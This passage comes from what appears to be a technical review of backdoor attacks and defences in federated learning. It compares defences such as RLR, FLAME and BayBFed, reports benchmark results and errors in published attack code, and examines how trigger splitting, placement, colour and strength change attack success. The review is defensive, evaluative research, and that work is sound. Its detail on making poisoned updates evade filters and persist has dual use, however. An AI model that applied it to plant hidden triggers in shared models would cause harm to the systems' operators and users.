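These results support FedXPro as a defence against attacks that reduce accuracy, but they do not show whether it would stop a backdoor. When malicious clients outnumbered honest ones and all used the same attack, FedXPro detected none of them, because the median had moved to the malicious group. When they used different attacks, they formed no single large group, and FedXPro still caught some of them.

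### Remembering past rounds

A server can also use many rounds of updates to estimate how reliable each client is. An early version, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019), gives every client a Beta prior with a mean of 0.5 for its chance of sending good updates. In each round, a separate filter classifies the client's update as good or bad, and the posterior mean becomes part of the client's weight.

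This belief can be no more accurate than the filter's decisions. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, an attacker whose backdoored updates pass the filter in all ten rounds has a posterior mean of 11/12, while an honest client has a posterior mean of 9/12 if its unusual data causes the filter to reject two of its ten updates.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a design for decentralised federated learning, replaces the filter with at least three evaluators that check whether an update improves accuracy on public validation data. Older outcomes gradually count for less. However, as in the sandal experiment, accuracy on clean data hardly reveals a backdoor, so a malicious client that also trains well on the main task could earn a good reputation. The thesis *A Markov-Bayesian Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in IoT Federated Learning* (2025) combines Bayesian uncertainty about each client with a reputation that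 changes over time, and gives risky clients less weight.

#### A controller that adjusts trust

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, tested a defence of this kind on an actual backdoor. For each client, the server records how well its model aligns with the shared one, how far its length departs from the median, and how it affects accuracy on a small validation set. These observations $o_i^t$ update the belief $b_i$ that client $i$ is honest or malicious:

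$$b_i^t \propto P(o_i^t \mid s_i^t)\, b_i^{t-1}$$

where $s_i^t$ is the client's true state. A neural network trained by trial and error, called a deep Q-network, then decides whether to raise, lower or hold each client's trust score, which multiplies the client's weight in the average.

The test used CIFAR-10, ten clients with unequal data, and a small network. Half of the clients took part in each of 50 rounds, and 20% were malicious. Over five runs, main-task accuracy averaged 61.5% and attack success 41.4%. When the data were much more unequal (α = 0.1), accuracy fell to 46.5% and attack success rose to 61.1%.

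The server could barely tell malicious clients from honest ones. Palit reports a ROC-AUC of 0.53, which means that a randomly chosen malicious client looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three other controllers, including one that acted at random, had lower average attack success, but their accuracy was only about 16%, so their models had hardly learned anything. The comparison did not include FedAvg, so it does not show whether the trust scores weakened the backdoor.

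The averaging formula may have contributed to the other controllers' poor accuracy. It multiplies each client's whole model by that client's trust score without dividing by the total trust. If every score fell to 0.5, every parameter in the shared model would be halved. A controller that set the scores poorly could therefore ruin the model, unless the code rescaled them.

Two of the assumptions would also be hard to meet in practice. Palit presents the method as suitable for secure aggregation, but the server needs each client's model to measure its direction and length. The reward for training the controller includes the attack success rate and whether the controller penalised the right clients. A real server would know neither, unless it trained the controller beforehand on simulated attacks.

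### Priors, evidence and decisions compared

| Defence | Prior | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayBFed | Initial model's distribution, then the client's last posterior | Client's weights and their similarity to the shared model | Remove above-average or repeated scores |
| Bayesian Robust Aggregation | Estimated share of honest clients | Distance from the mean update | Weight by probability of honesty |
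| FedBayes | Mean and spread of each layer in the shared model | Difference in cumulative probability | Weight each client's parameters separately |
| FedXPro | Distances of the closest half of clients | Client's own distance | Remove if reconstruction is near zero |
| Adaptive model averaging | 50% chance of a good update | A filter's past verdicts | Weight by posterior mean |
| Trust-aware deep Q-network | Belief from the previous round | Direction, length and effect on validation accuracy | Raise, lower or hold trust |

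Bayesian Robust Aggregation is the closest of these to textbook Bayesian reasoning, because its weights are probabilities derived from an explicit model of honest and corrupted clients. When a backdoor gets through, an operator can also see which assumption failed, namely that malicious updates do not fit the model's distribution of honest updates.

The defences also suit different federations. Those that carry beliefs about clients from round to round must identify returning clients, and they gather little evidence about a phone that takes part only once in a federation of millions. Bayesian Robust Aggregation, FedBayes and FedXPro can assess a client on its first appearance, but they keep no record between rounds, so evidence never builds up against an attacker who sends a slightly suspicious update in every round.

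## How test settings and code errors change the results

One retest of RLR on CIFAR-10 found an attack success rate of 2.2%, while another found 71.6% for the same kind of backdoor. To reduce such disagreements, Dao and colleagues built BackFed, which runs attacks and defences in one program under the same conditions. In the latest version of their paper, they criticise inconsistent settings, unrealistic assumptions about attackers, and programming errors that inflated the published results of several attacks. Their tests include RLR but not BayBFed.

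### A common set-up

The standard test on CIFAR-10 has 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, samples ten per round and splits the data with α = 0.5. A ResNet-18 model first trains for 2,000 rounds without an attacker and reaches 74.0% accuracy. Dao and colleagues then run each defence for 300 attack-free rounds so that training can adjust to it, because a rule such as norm clipping changes how the model learns. The attack lasts 300 rounds, of which about a third include no malicious client and only about 6% include three or more.

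The verdict on a defence can depend on whether it is judged by the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest rate in any round, or the backdoor's lifespan after the attack stops. In one comparison that used a fixed patch as the trigger, the backdoor lasted 263 rounds under FedAvg and only six under the median, although the average success rates were similar, at 58.2% and 59.5% respectively. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) also treats durability as a central part of a fair evaluation.

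### Settings that favour one side

Malicious updates are harder to spot when classes are spread unevenly across clients, and placing malicious clients in every round gives honest training less chance to erase the backdoor. A larger malicious share usually helps the attacker, although it can also help a filter such as BayBFed. The distributed backdoor attack, which splits a trigger among clients, did worse than a fixed patch when Dao and colleagues sampled clients at random. Forcing malicious clients into every round can also help the server, because their number stays constant and a fixed setting such as RLR's θ or Krum's $f$ can suit every round.

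Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate made a fixed-patch attack succeed sooner but also let honest clients remove the backdoor sooner. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to form and lasted longer. A low rate therefore looks better than a high one if the test ends when the attack does, but worse if the test measures how long the backdoor lasts afterwards. Dao and colleagues recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

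Attackers also benefit from sharing data. Neurotoxin, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, lasted longer when all malicious clients trained on the same dataset. With different datasets, each client chose a different set of parameters to avoid, so their combined updates covered more of the model and overlapped more with honest updates, which could overwrite them. A single attacker can easily copy one dataset to several devices, so sharing is a reasonable assumption, but a paper should state it.

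Most tests also leave out time limits. Dao and colleagues found that most of the attacks needed much more training time and computation than an honest client uses. A server that sets a deadline for updates could therefore exclude some of these attacks without inspecting the updates.

### Errors in published attack code

Dao and colleagues also reviewed the attacks' official code and found that some of it added the trigger after normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values before a picture enters the network. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and normalisation subtracts 0.5 and then divides by 0.25, the rescaled values run from −2 to 2. Adding 1 to a white pixel after this step gives 3, which corresponds to a brightness of 1.25. No picture contains a pixel brighter than white, so the test measures an attack that nobody could carry out with an image file.

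The code for A3FL, an attack that tunes its trigger to the changing model, had a related fault. It allowed trigger values outside the range that pixels can have, so the optimiser had more freedom than a real attacker would.

In Neurotoxin's code, the training and test data overlapped. A model can score well on images from its training data by memorising them, even if the trigger works poorly on new ones.

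The fourth error was a faulty distance calculation in 3DFed, an attack that constrains the malicious client's training, masks its updates with noise and adds decoy models to mislead filters. If an attack uses a distance to keep its updates close to honest ones, an error in that distance changes the balance between how strong the attack is and how hard it is to detect, so the published results come from a different method than the one the paper describes.

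Dao and colleagues conclude that the errors made the attacks look stronger than they were. Obioma and colleagues and *FedBAP* both found that RLR failed against A3FL, and if they used the official attack code, part of that failure may come from triggers that no image could contain. The errors probably don't explain all of it, because A3FL still had a success rate of 96.9% under FedAvg in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, although that figure is only informative if the run used corrected code.

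### One-round and many-round attacks

The biggest reversals in the benchmark come from changing the number of rounds in which malicious clients attack. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The last column gives main-task accuracy when Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with each rule and no attacker.

| Server's rule | Fixed patch, one round | Fixed patch, many rounds | A3FL, many rounds | Accuracy, no attack |
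|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.4% | 58.2% | 96.9% | 74.8% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 98.9% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% | 70.8% |
| RFA | 23.3% | 81.0% | 99.4% | 68.9% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 31.9% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| RLR | 0.0% | 11.3% | 64.5% | 27.9% |

A researcher who tested only the one-round attack would recommend the trimmed mean and reject Krum. The many-round attack leads to the opposite advice.

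In the one-round attack, trimming removes the extreme values of the scaled update. In the many-round attack, malicious clients poison only a small part of their data. Dao and colleagues conclude that the median and trimmed mean cannot stop such an attack because its updates differ too little from honest ones. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean and RFA made the backdoor more successful than under FedAvg, possibly because they discarded or down-weighted unusual honest updates that would have helped to erase it. The median did better on Federated EMNIST, where it reduced the fixed patch's success rate from 65.2% to 26.4%.

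Krum failed in the one-round test for a different reason. According to Dao and colleagues, the scaled malicious updates lay far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum selected a malicious update. Krum did not fail this way on handwritten characters, where it kept the one-round attack to 0.6%.

None of these rules reliably stopped optimised triggers. Every rule except Krum and RLR left A3FL's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 90% or more. IBA, an attack that uses a neural network to generate its trigger, succeeded 100% of the time against every rule except RLR.

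### RLR in the benchmark

RLR's results on CIFAR-10 look good when averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but much worse on the other measures.

| Attack | FedAvg, last 30 rounds | RLR, last 30 rounds | FedAvg, highest | RLR, highest | FedAvg, lifespan | RLR, lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 11.3% | 70.5% | 100% | 263 | 97 |
| Split trigger | 37.8% | 23.4% | 46.1% | 100% | 0 | 10 |
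| Edge-case | 46.6% | 2.8% | 50.5% | 100% | 0 | 133 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 64.5% | 98.2% | 100% | 299 | 28 |
| IBA | 100% | 60.8% | 100% | 100% | 299 | 68 |

Under RLR, every attack reached a 100% success rate in at least one round, including three that never exceeded 71% under FedAvg. The edge-case results are especially odd because the success rate averaged 2.8% at the end of the attack, yet the backdoor's recorded lifespan was 133 rounds. The rate must have risen again after the malicious clients stopped attacking.

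These swings may come from an unstable model rather than from a backdoor that disappears and returns. If a damaged model assigns almost every picture to one class, its attack success rate is near 100% when that class is the attacker's and near zero otherwise. Main-task accuracy in the same rounds would help distinguish the two explanations.

RLR's effect on accuracy makes instability plausible. Without any attacker, accuracy was 27.9% with RLR and 74.8% with FedAvg. This loss of 46.9 percentage points is far larger than in the earlier retests. Dao and colleagues list these figures with their Federated EMNIST results, but they may belong to CIFAR-10, where the loss would also be severe. FedAvg's 74.8% is close to the pretrained CIFAR-10 model's 74.0%, and FoolsGold's 10.2% is about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

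In the tests by Dao and colleagues, as in the CIFAR-10 retests by Wilkerson and colleagues, only ten clients vote in each round, which makes it harder for RLR to work well. A threshold of θ = 4 would satisfy both of the limits described earlier in about 99% of rounds, so the number of attackers is not the difficulty. Dao and colleagues leave the defences' settings to their program's configuration files, and comparing several thresholds would show how much accuracy RLR could recover. RLR adds little computing time, taking 0.37 seconds to combine a round's updates compared with 0.35 for FedAvg.

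On Federated EMNIST, RLR appears to be the most effective rule by a wide margin:

| Attack | FedAvg, last 30 rounds | RLR, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| Split trigger | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Edge-case | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| A3FL | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| IBA | 97.6% | 73.9% |

The split trigger had no effect even without a defence, so RLR had three clear successes and one partial one. Dao and colleagues hypothesise that A3FL's optimised trigger exploits features the model already associates with the target class, and that RLR may weaken this association when it reverses malicious updates, making the model harder to fool. They did not test this directly. A model that has lost much of its accuracy might also respond less to any trigger, so a fair test would compare RLR with an undefended model of equal accuracy.

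### Filters that catch most attackers

The benchmark also includes defences that try to identify malicious clients, as BayBFed does. Dao and colleagues measure recall, the share of malicious updates that the server removes, and precision, the share of removed updates that are malicious.

Against the fixed patch on CIFAR-10, FLAME had a recall of 11.5% and a precision of 4.1%. These figures imply that, in rounds with an attacker, it removed nearly half of the honest updates and was about four times as likely to exclude an honest client as a malicious one. The attack success rate rose from 58.2% without a defence to 84.2% with FLAME.

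Multi-Krum did best on CIFAR-10, with a recall of 83.0% and an attack success rate of 12.2%, but it had an unrealistic advantage because Dao and colleagues told the server how many malicious updates each round contained. Changing the dataset reversed its ranking against DeepSight, a filter that inspects and clusters the clients' models. On Federated EMNIST, Multi-Krum's recall against the same attack was only 26.3%, while DeepSight's was 93.7%, up from 10.4% on CIFAR-10.

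High recall did not guarantee protection. Dao and colleagues write that detection fell to nearly random or ineffective levels against A3FL and IBA, but their figures for Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 contradict this. Multi-Krum removed 84.5% of A3FL's malicious updates and 81.8% of IBA's, yet the attacks still succeeded 60.5% and 100% of the time, respectively. With an average of one malicious client per round, about 46 of A3FL's updates would have passed the filter in 300 rounds. Some of the attacks' success may also come from the trigger, since an optimised trigger can fool an unpoisoned model.

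The benchmark also measures false alarms in rounds without an attacker, which BayBFed's tests did not. BackdoorIndicator, a filter that gives clients' models an extra task to reveal backdoors, removed 99.1% of honest updates in such rounds, and accuracy fell to 61.3%. FLAME removed 39.3%, yet accuracy was 72.6%. A filter can therefore discard many honest updates with little effect on average accuracy, although accuracy may still fall for clients with rare data.

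### How unequal data hides malicious clients

Ye and colleagues examined in more detail how unequal data affects nine filters. They used six datasets and, by default, 100 clients, of which 25 took part in each round. Malicious clients made up 30% of participants, poisoned a fifth of their data and used a split trigger. A defence counted as successful if it kept attack success below 20% and lowered accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

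In general, a filter had to catch more than 95% of malicious clients to meet that standard. On CIFAR-10, differences in the clients' class mix caused the most failures:

| What the server compares | Defence | Attack success where it failed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between whole updates | FLAME | 91.87% at α = 0.1 | Honest updates differed as much as malicious ones |
| Frequency patterns in updates | FreqFed | 93.45% at α = 0.1 | Unequal data changed the patterns more than the backdoor did |
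| A client's update with a prediction from past rounds | FLDetector | 96.3% at α = 0.1 | Predictions for honest clients became inaccurate |
| Changes to the last layer | FoolsGold | Above 92% with unequal class mixes | The last layer reflects the client's own class mix |
| Clients' updates with one trained on the server's clean data | FLTrust | Above 92% in most unequal settings | The server's data did not resemble the clients' data |
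| Models' errors on clean data | FLShield | Above 93% with the most unequal class mixes | Honest models had learned only some classes |

Checking the last layer worked poorly only when clients had different class mixes. On a set of loan applications, where clients had similar class mixes but different amounts and kinds of data, the only defences that worked were FoolsGold and another that checks the last layer. Adding different amounts of noise to clients' pictures had little effect on any of the filters. Unequal dataset sizes weakened FLAME and FreqFed, because a malicious client with few pictures learned less of the backdoor and so sent an update that looked more normal.

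Harder tasks caused filters to fail even with IID data. Almost every filter failed on CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but many more images and greater variety. Larger networks also led to more failures.

A stronger attack was often easier to stop. When each client held data from two classes, FoolsGold stopped the attack if malicious clients poisoned 40% or 50% of their data, but not if they poisoned 20%. With the same data split, FLAME stopped the attack if malicious clients made three or more passes over their data, but not if they made one. A test with heavy poisoning can therefore make a filter look more reliable than it is.

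Ye and colleagues argue that every filter must fail when clients differ enough. Suppose each honest client holds pictures from a single class, and a malicious client labels unusual aeroplanes as trucks. Each client's update then links one kind of picture to one label, and the server cannot check which label is false. In their test of this case, only FoolsGold succeeded, because the malicious clients all used similar pictures. The argument also applies to BayBFed. RLR is outside the study's scope because it does not identify malicious clients.

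Ye and colleagues and the benchmark both tested FLAME against a split trigger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and α = 0.5, but their results differ sharply. Ye and colleagues found that FLAME caught nearly all the malicious clients. In the benchmark, it caught 35.6%, and attack success was higher with FLAME (49.6%) than without it (37.8%). The benchmark had ten clients per round instead of 25, and usually one malicious client or none, so FLAME had fewer updates to form an honest group from. A difference in poisoning rates could also contribute. Papers need to report more than α for their results to be comparable.

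### Small misses over a long training run

A filter that misses a few malicious updates may still look effective in a short test. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* calls the cumulative effect of such misses backdoor leakage. Many real systems keep training as their data change, so this leakage can build up for as long as they run.

A simplified calculation shows when this matters. Let $b_t$ be the strength of the backdoor after round $t$, with 1 the level at which it works. Missed updates add $\varepsilon$ per round, and honest training removes a fraction $\delta$ of what is there:

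$$b_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,b_t + \varepsilon, \qquad b_t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\big(1-(1-\delta)^t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the backdoor's strength never exceeds 0.2. If honest training removes only 0.5% per round ($\delta = 0.005$), the strength reaches 0.79 after 100 rounds and passes 1 after 139, so a 100-round test would miss the failure. Leakage is therefore most dangerous with backdoors that honest data rarely contradicts, such as those based on edge cases.

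The paper tested nine versions of existing defences, including FLAME, FoolsGold and Multi-Krum, on EMNIST, with similar data at every client and attackers in every round. At the end of a long run with 15% malicious clients, attack success was at least 98.7% against all nine. Including attackers in every round made the test severe. If clients were sampled at random instead, the backdoor would probably leak past the defences more slowly.

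The proposed remedy, shadow learning, trains two models. The main model learns from every client and acquires the backdoor. The shadow model starts from scratch, learns only from clients that pass a filter, and stops training early, before the remaining poison can take effect. After training, the main model classifies each picture first. If it predicts the attacker's target class, the system uses the shadow model's prediction instead.

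Shadow learning kept attack success to 0.7% with 15% malicious clients and 5.0% with 45%. However, the server has to know or infer the target class, and clients have to send the server averages of the model's internal activations for pictures in that class. When clients had unequal data and sent averages over all their pictures instead, attack success was between 57% and 74%. Malicious clients in the tests also poisoned their data but otherwise followed the training procedure, so the tests did not cover scaled updates.

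Leakage can also make later attacks harder to detect. Ye and colleagues point out that a missed malicious update becomes part of the model every client receives in the next round, so the server's standard of comparison shifts towards the backdoor. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for training in which clients exchange models directly instead of through a central server, describes a similar process. Each client sees only a few neighbours, and as poisoned models spread among them, further malicious updates begin to look normal.

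The leakage tests did not include RLR or BayBFed. RLR might resist leakage better than a filter, because its reversals can undo part of an existing backdoor. But the backdoor partly returned when Ozdayi and colleagues switched RLR on late in training with the lower of their two thresholds.

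## How the choice of trigger changes what a test measures

Researchers often test defences against DBA, the attack that splits a trigger among several malicious clients. In one such test on CIFAR-10, RLR held attack success to 8.5%. How strongly this result supports RLR depends on whether split triggers are harder to stop. Xie and colleagues had reported that splitting a trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect, but in November 2026 Lian and colleagues found that most of this advantage came from the number of malicious clients. In its usual layout, a split trigger was no harder to stop than a whole one.

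### Separating the split from the extra attackers

In the original comparison, the four clients that each used one piece of the trigger together sent four times as many malicious updates as the single client that used the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance in an appendix, where they let the single client attack as often as the group, with proportionately less poisoned data each time. When the single client poisoned a smaller share of each batch, the whole trigger did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the split trigger did better on MNIST and a set of loan records. When the single client used a smaller part of its dataset for each update, the split trigger lasted longer.

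Lian and colleagues added the missing comparison, a test with four malicious clients that all use the whole trigger. Comparing it with a test of one such client shows the effect of adding attackers, while comparing it with a test of four clients that each use one piece shows the effect of splitting the trigger. The data and the order in which the server sampled clients stayed the same.

The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round and combined their updates with FedAvg, starting from a model that had already learned the main task. The trigger was four short bars, a few pixels apart, in the top left corner. In the main setting, the server sampled malicious clients like any others for 200 rounds, and these clients did not scale their updates. Another 100 rounds of honest training followed. The study consisted of 875 runs on nine combinations of dataset and network, with five random seeds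 for each comparison.

The table gives average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 without a defence.

| Malicious clients | ResNet-18, end of attack | ResNet-18, 100 rounds later | VGG-11, end of attack | VGG-11, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% | 46.3% | 23.7% |
| Four, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% | 81.1% | 60.8% |
| Four, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% | 75.4% | 44.3% |
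| Four, two pieces each | 88.4% | 56.6% | 82.4% | 58.8% |

Success on ResNet-18 rose by 35 points between the first and third rows, but the second row shows that the whole gain came from the extra clients, not from splitting the trigger. Giving each client two overlapping pieces made the backdoor last about as long as the whole trigger did, with half as many altered pixels in each picture.

Adding attackers raised attack success with every seed in all 30 comparisons, and the average increase per comparison ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest increase came from using 14 attackers instead of one. Where Lian and colleagues considered the split-trigger and whole-trigger attacks equally tuned, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

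Tuning can affect which attack looks stronger, because a piece of a trigger can take longer to learn than the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues tested the whole trigger to choose how many passes malicious clients made over their data. They settled on two passes for small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. At that setting, the split trigger often failed completely, and its average success was up to 56.1 points below that of the whole trigger. With six passes, the best setting for both attacks, the split trigger did better than the whole trigger by 0.8 to 8.7 points.

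The number of trigger pixels is harder to equalise between whole and split triggers. On CIFAR-10, the whole trigger covers 24 pixels and a piece covers six, so a client that poisons five pictures in a batch alters 120 pixels with the whole trigger and 30 with a piece. Lian and colleagues also tested four clients that put the whole trigger on a quarter as many pictures. On ResNet-18, the split trigger was 5.8 points ahead of this whole-trigger attack at the end of the attack and 1.5 points behind it after 100 honest rounds.

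They also recreated the scaled attack by Xie and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with somewhat different training settings. After 100 honest rounds, four clients that each used a piece of the trigger retained 8.5 points more attack success than one client that had attacked once, in line with the original result. Four clients that each used the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more than that single client. One client that attacked four times retained 6.1 points less than the four with the whole trigger, but more than the four with pieces.

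### Pieces that work on their own

In the example by Xie and colleagues, only the complete four-piece trigger changed how the model classified a handwritten digit. Lian and colleagues measured the success of every combination of the pieces to see whether this was typical.

In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. If the full trigger works on 90% of pictures, for example, the best piece would work on about 77% of them in the first case and 17% in the second. A single piece reached a success rate of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces and in none of the 60 trained on the whole trigger.

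This makes sense because each client trains the model to treat its own piece as enough to indicate the target class, and none trains it to require all the pieces together. The model therefore learns several partly effective triggers. A defence could in principle disable the full pattern but leave one of the pieces working, and a test that used only the full pattern would miss the remaining trigger.

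The contrast may not hold for other kinds of data. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier study of graphs in which a single piece of the trigger could work as well as the whole trigger, even when the attacker had trained only on the whole one.

### Close together or in the corners

The effect of splitting also depends on where the pieces are. Lian and colleagues moved the same four bars to the four corners of the picture and again compared the split trigger with the whole one. The table shows how far ahead the split trigger was after 100 honest rounds.

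| Dataset and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 points | +16.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 points | +10.0 points |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 points | +18.5 points |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs), ResNet-18 | −1.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four corner tests, the split trigger did better with every seed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the bars raised the split trigger's success by 28.5 points and the whole trigger's by only 2.3. On the small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the split trigger in the corners trailed by about 63 points at the end of the attack. Lian and colleagues did not repeat those tests with more training passes, and their range of −16.5 to +18.5 does not include them.

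Xie and colleagues had found the opposite in their image tests. Pieces in the four corners gave low attack success, which they attributed to the way convolutional networks process small neighbouring areas. But they used a few scaled updates, while Lian and colleagues used ordinary updates over many rounds, and neither study tested corner pieces under both conditions. It is also unclear why corners worked better for Lian and colleagues, because moving the bars changes their distance both from one another and from the object in the middle of the picture.

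### Split triggers against defences

Lian and colleagues repeated the attack, with the bars close together, against four defences. Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust kept the success rate of every version below 3% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the whole trigger did better against all four defences.

| Defence | Success, whole trigger | Success, one piece each | Malicious updates admitted, whole trigger | Malicious updates admitted, one piece each |
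|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |

Testing FLAME only with the split trigger would give an attack success rate of 8.8%, although the same four clients could reach 27.7% with the whole trigger. The filters also admitted slightly fewer of the updates trained on pieces of the trigger, so splitting it did not make the updates harder to detect.

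The original RLR experiments fit this pattern, because the whole plus sign was also the stronger attack under plain FedAvg. Ozdayi and colleagues tested RLR against both attacks, so their result doesn't rest on the weaker one alone. Clients that train on the same trigger are likely to push many of the same parameters in the same direction. Splitting the trigger might help RLR, because clients with different pieces may agree on fewer parameters and so cast fewer votes together. Lian and colleagues did not run RLR, so this is untested.

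#### Repairing a finished model

A server can also try to remove a backdoor after training. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger, a step called trigger inversion, then retrains the model to give the correct label when the reconstructed pattern is present. Lian and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 models using 100 clean images.

| Network and layout | Whole trigger, before and after | Split trigger, before and after | Best single piece after repair, split trigger |
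|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | 87.0% to 20.9% | 86.4% to 11.7% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18, corners | 85.7% to 35.4% | 92.7% to 58.4% | 11.2% |
| VGG-11, close together | 81.1% to 27.7% | 75.4% to 19.0% | 23.3% |

The split trigger was easier to remove when the bars were close together and much harder when they were in the corners. In the corner test, its lead over the whole trigger grew from about 7 points to 23.0. The repair also lowered main-task accuracy by between 5 and 10 points. Two simpler methods, fine-tuning and pruning inactive parts of the network, barely affected the backdoors.

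The study counted a piece of the trigger as missed if, after the repair, the full trigger succeeded less than 20% of the time but that piece alone still succeeded at least 50% of the time. No repaired model met this criterion, so the danger of leaving a working piece behind remains hypothetical. The average for VGG-11 came closest, because the best single piece worked slightly more often than the full trigger after the repair.

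### What published tests leave out

Lian and colleagues also examined fifteen peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 that used DBA in their experiments. Eleven proposed defences, including RLR, FLAME and FreqFed, and four proposed attacks. None of the fifteen tested whether a single piece of the trigger worked on its own.

Four of the papers do not give the number of malicious clients in the DBA test, and eight do not specify whether those clients took part in every round. Only one reports whether the malicious clients scaled their updates. One paper deliberately ran a whole-trigger attack with the same number of attackers. Three others, including the RLR paper, included such an attack but did not present it as a comparison with DBA. Lian and colleagues also considered auditing BayBFed but left it out because its paper did not include a DBA test.

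The fifteen papers are a selection, so these counts do not give the rate of such omissions in the whole literature. The experiments cover only patches on images, with four pieces and either FedAvg or one of four defences. The researchers added the corner, repair and scaled-attack tests after seeing the main results. With five seeds, even an effect in the same direction every time has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The large effect of adding attackers is well supported because it recurs across many settings, but another group needs to confirm the advantage of corner placement.

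### Natural triggers and their colour

Most of these tests use artificial patches, but an attacker could choose an object that belongs in the scene. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to portraits and a small blue hat above stop signs. Two of the eight clients in every round were malicious. The attack, SABLE, trains the model to represent a picture differently when the trigger is present, while keeping the malicious update close to the shared model.

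The paper never tests a corner patch with the same attack, so its experiments do not establish its conclusion that tests with corner patches underestimate the threat. They do show that the training method matters. On the portraits with ResNet-18 and Multi-Krum, the sunglasses trigger succeeded 52.1% of the time after ordinary poisoning and 84.5% with SABLE. Against FLAME, the rates were almost equal, at 59.3% and 59.8%.

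*Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) then changed only the colour of the accessory. Ten clients, two of them malicious, trained a model to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey. The attackers tried to make it mistake black hair for blond or blond hair for black, using black or white masks and sunglasses. The table gives attack success rates for ordinary poisoning with no defence and for SABLE against Multi-Krum.

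| Accessory and target class | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, Multi-Krum | White, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask, black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses, blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses, black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The colour closer to the target class did better in all eight comparisons. The paper reports a gain of about 3% to 7%, but the gaps in its results range from 2.8 to 14.3 points. The largest gap is unreliable because the black mask's success rate had a standard deviation of 35.5 points and the paper does not state the number of runs.

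It also gives no success rate for an unattacked model. A white mask might make a model slightly more likely to classify hair as blond even without a backdoor. Part of the colour effect could then be ordinary misclassification, as when an unattacked model classified handwritten 1s as 7s. The results are still a reason to test more than one colour, because a defence tested only with black masks against the blond class would look better than one tested with white masks.

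### Trigger strength and information leaks

Triggers can also be weak or strong in data other than images, such as network traffic. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) studied models that classify network connections as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. Malicious clients added a fixed amount to some of the measurements for a connection and labelled the connection harmless. The defences, which included FLTrust and the paper's own method, RepGuard, relied on a small set of trusted data at the server. RepGuard compares the internal features of each client's model with those of a model trained on the trusted data.

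Tusar and Sazid first removed several sources of leakage, which is information that a real defence would not have or that should not pass from test data into training. Earlier experiments, including their own, had used the test data to put measurements on a common scale and had taken the server's trusted data from the clients' data. Some defences had also checked models with the attacker's exact trigger. When Tusar and Sazid gave RepGuard the exact trigger, attack success fell from 49% to 12%. They did not measure the effects of the other leaks separately.

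One experiment on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset varied only the size of the trigger. At a size of 0.5, attack success was 40% with FedAvg, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At sizes of 2 and above, it was close to 100% with all three. The same defence can therefore look effective or useless depending on the trigger size a researcher chooses.

One possible reason is that a strong trigger may need a smaller change to the model, which gives the server less to detect. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, and the attacker needs to raise the score for "harmless" by 1. If the trigger adds 0.5 to a measurement, its weight must increase by 2, but if the trigger adds 5, an increase of 0.2 is enough. The networks in the tests were more complex, but the same principle may apply. However, strong triggers are easier to notice in the traffic itself.

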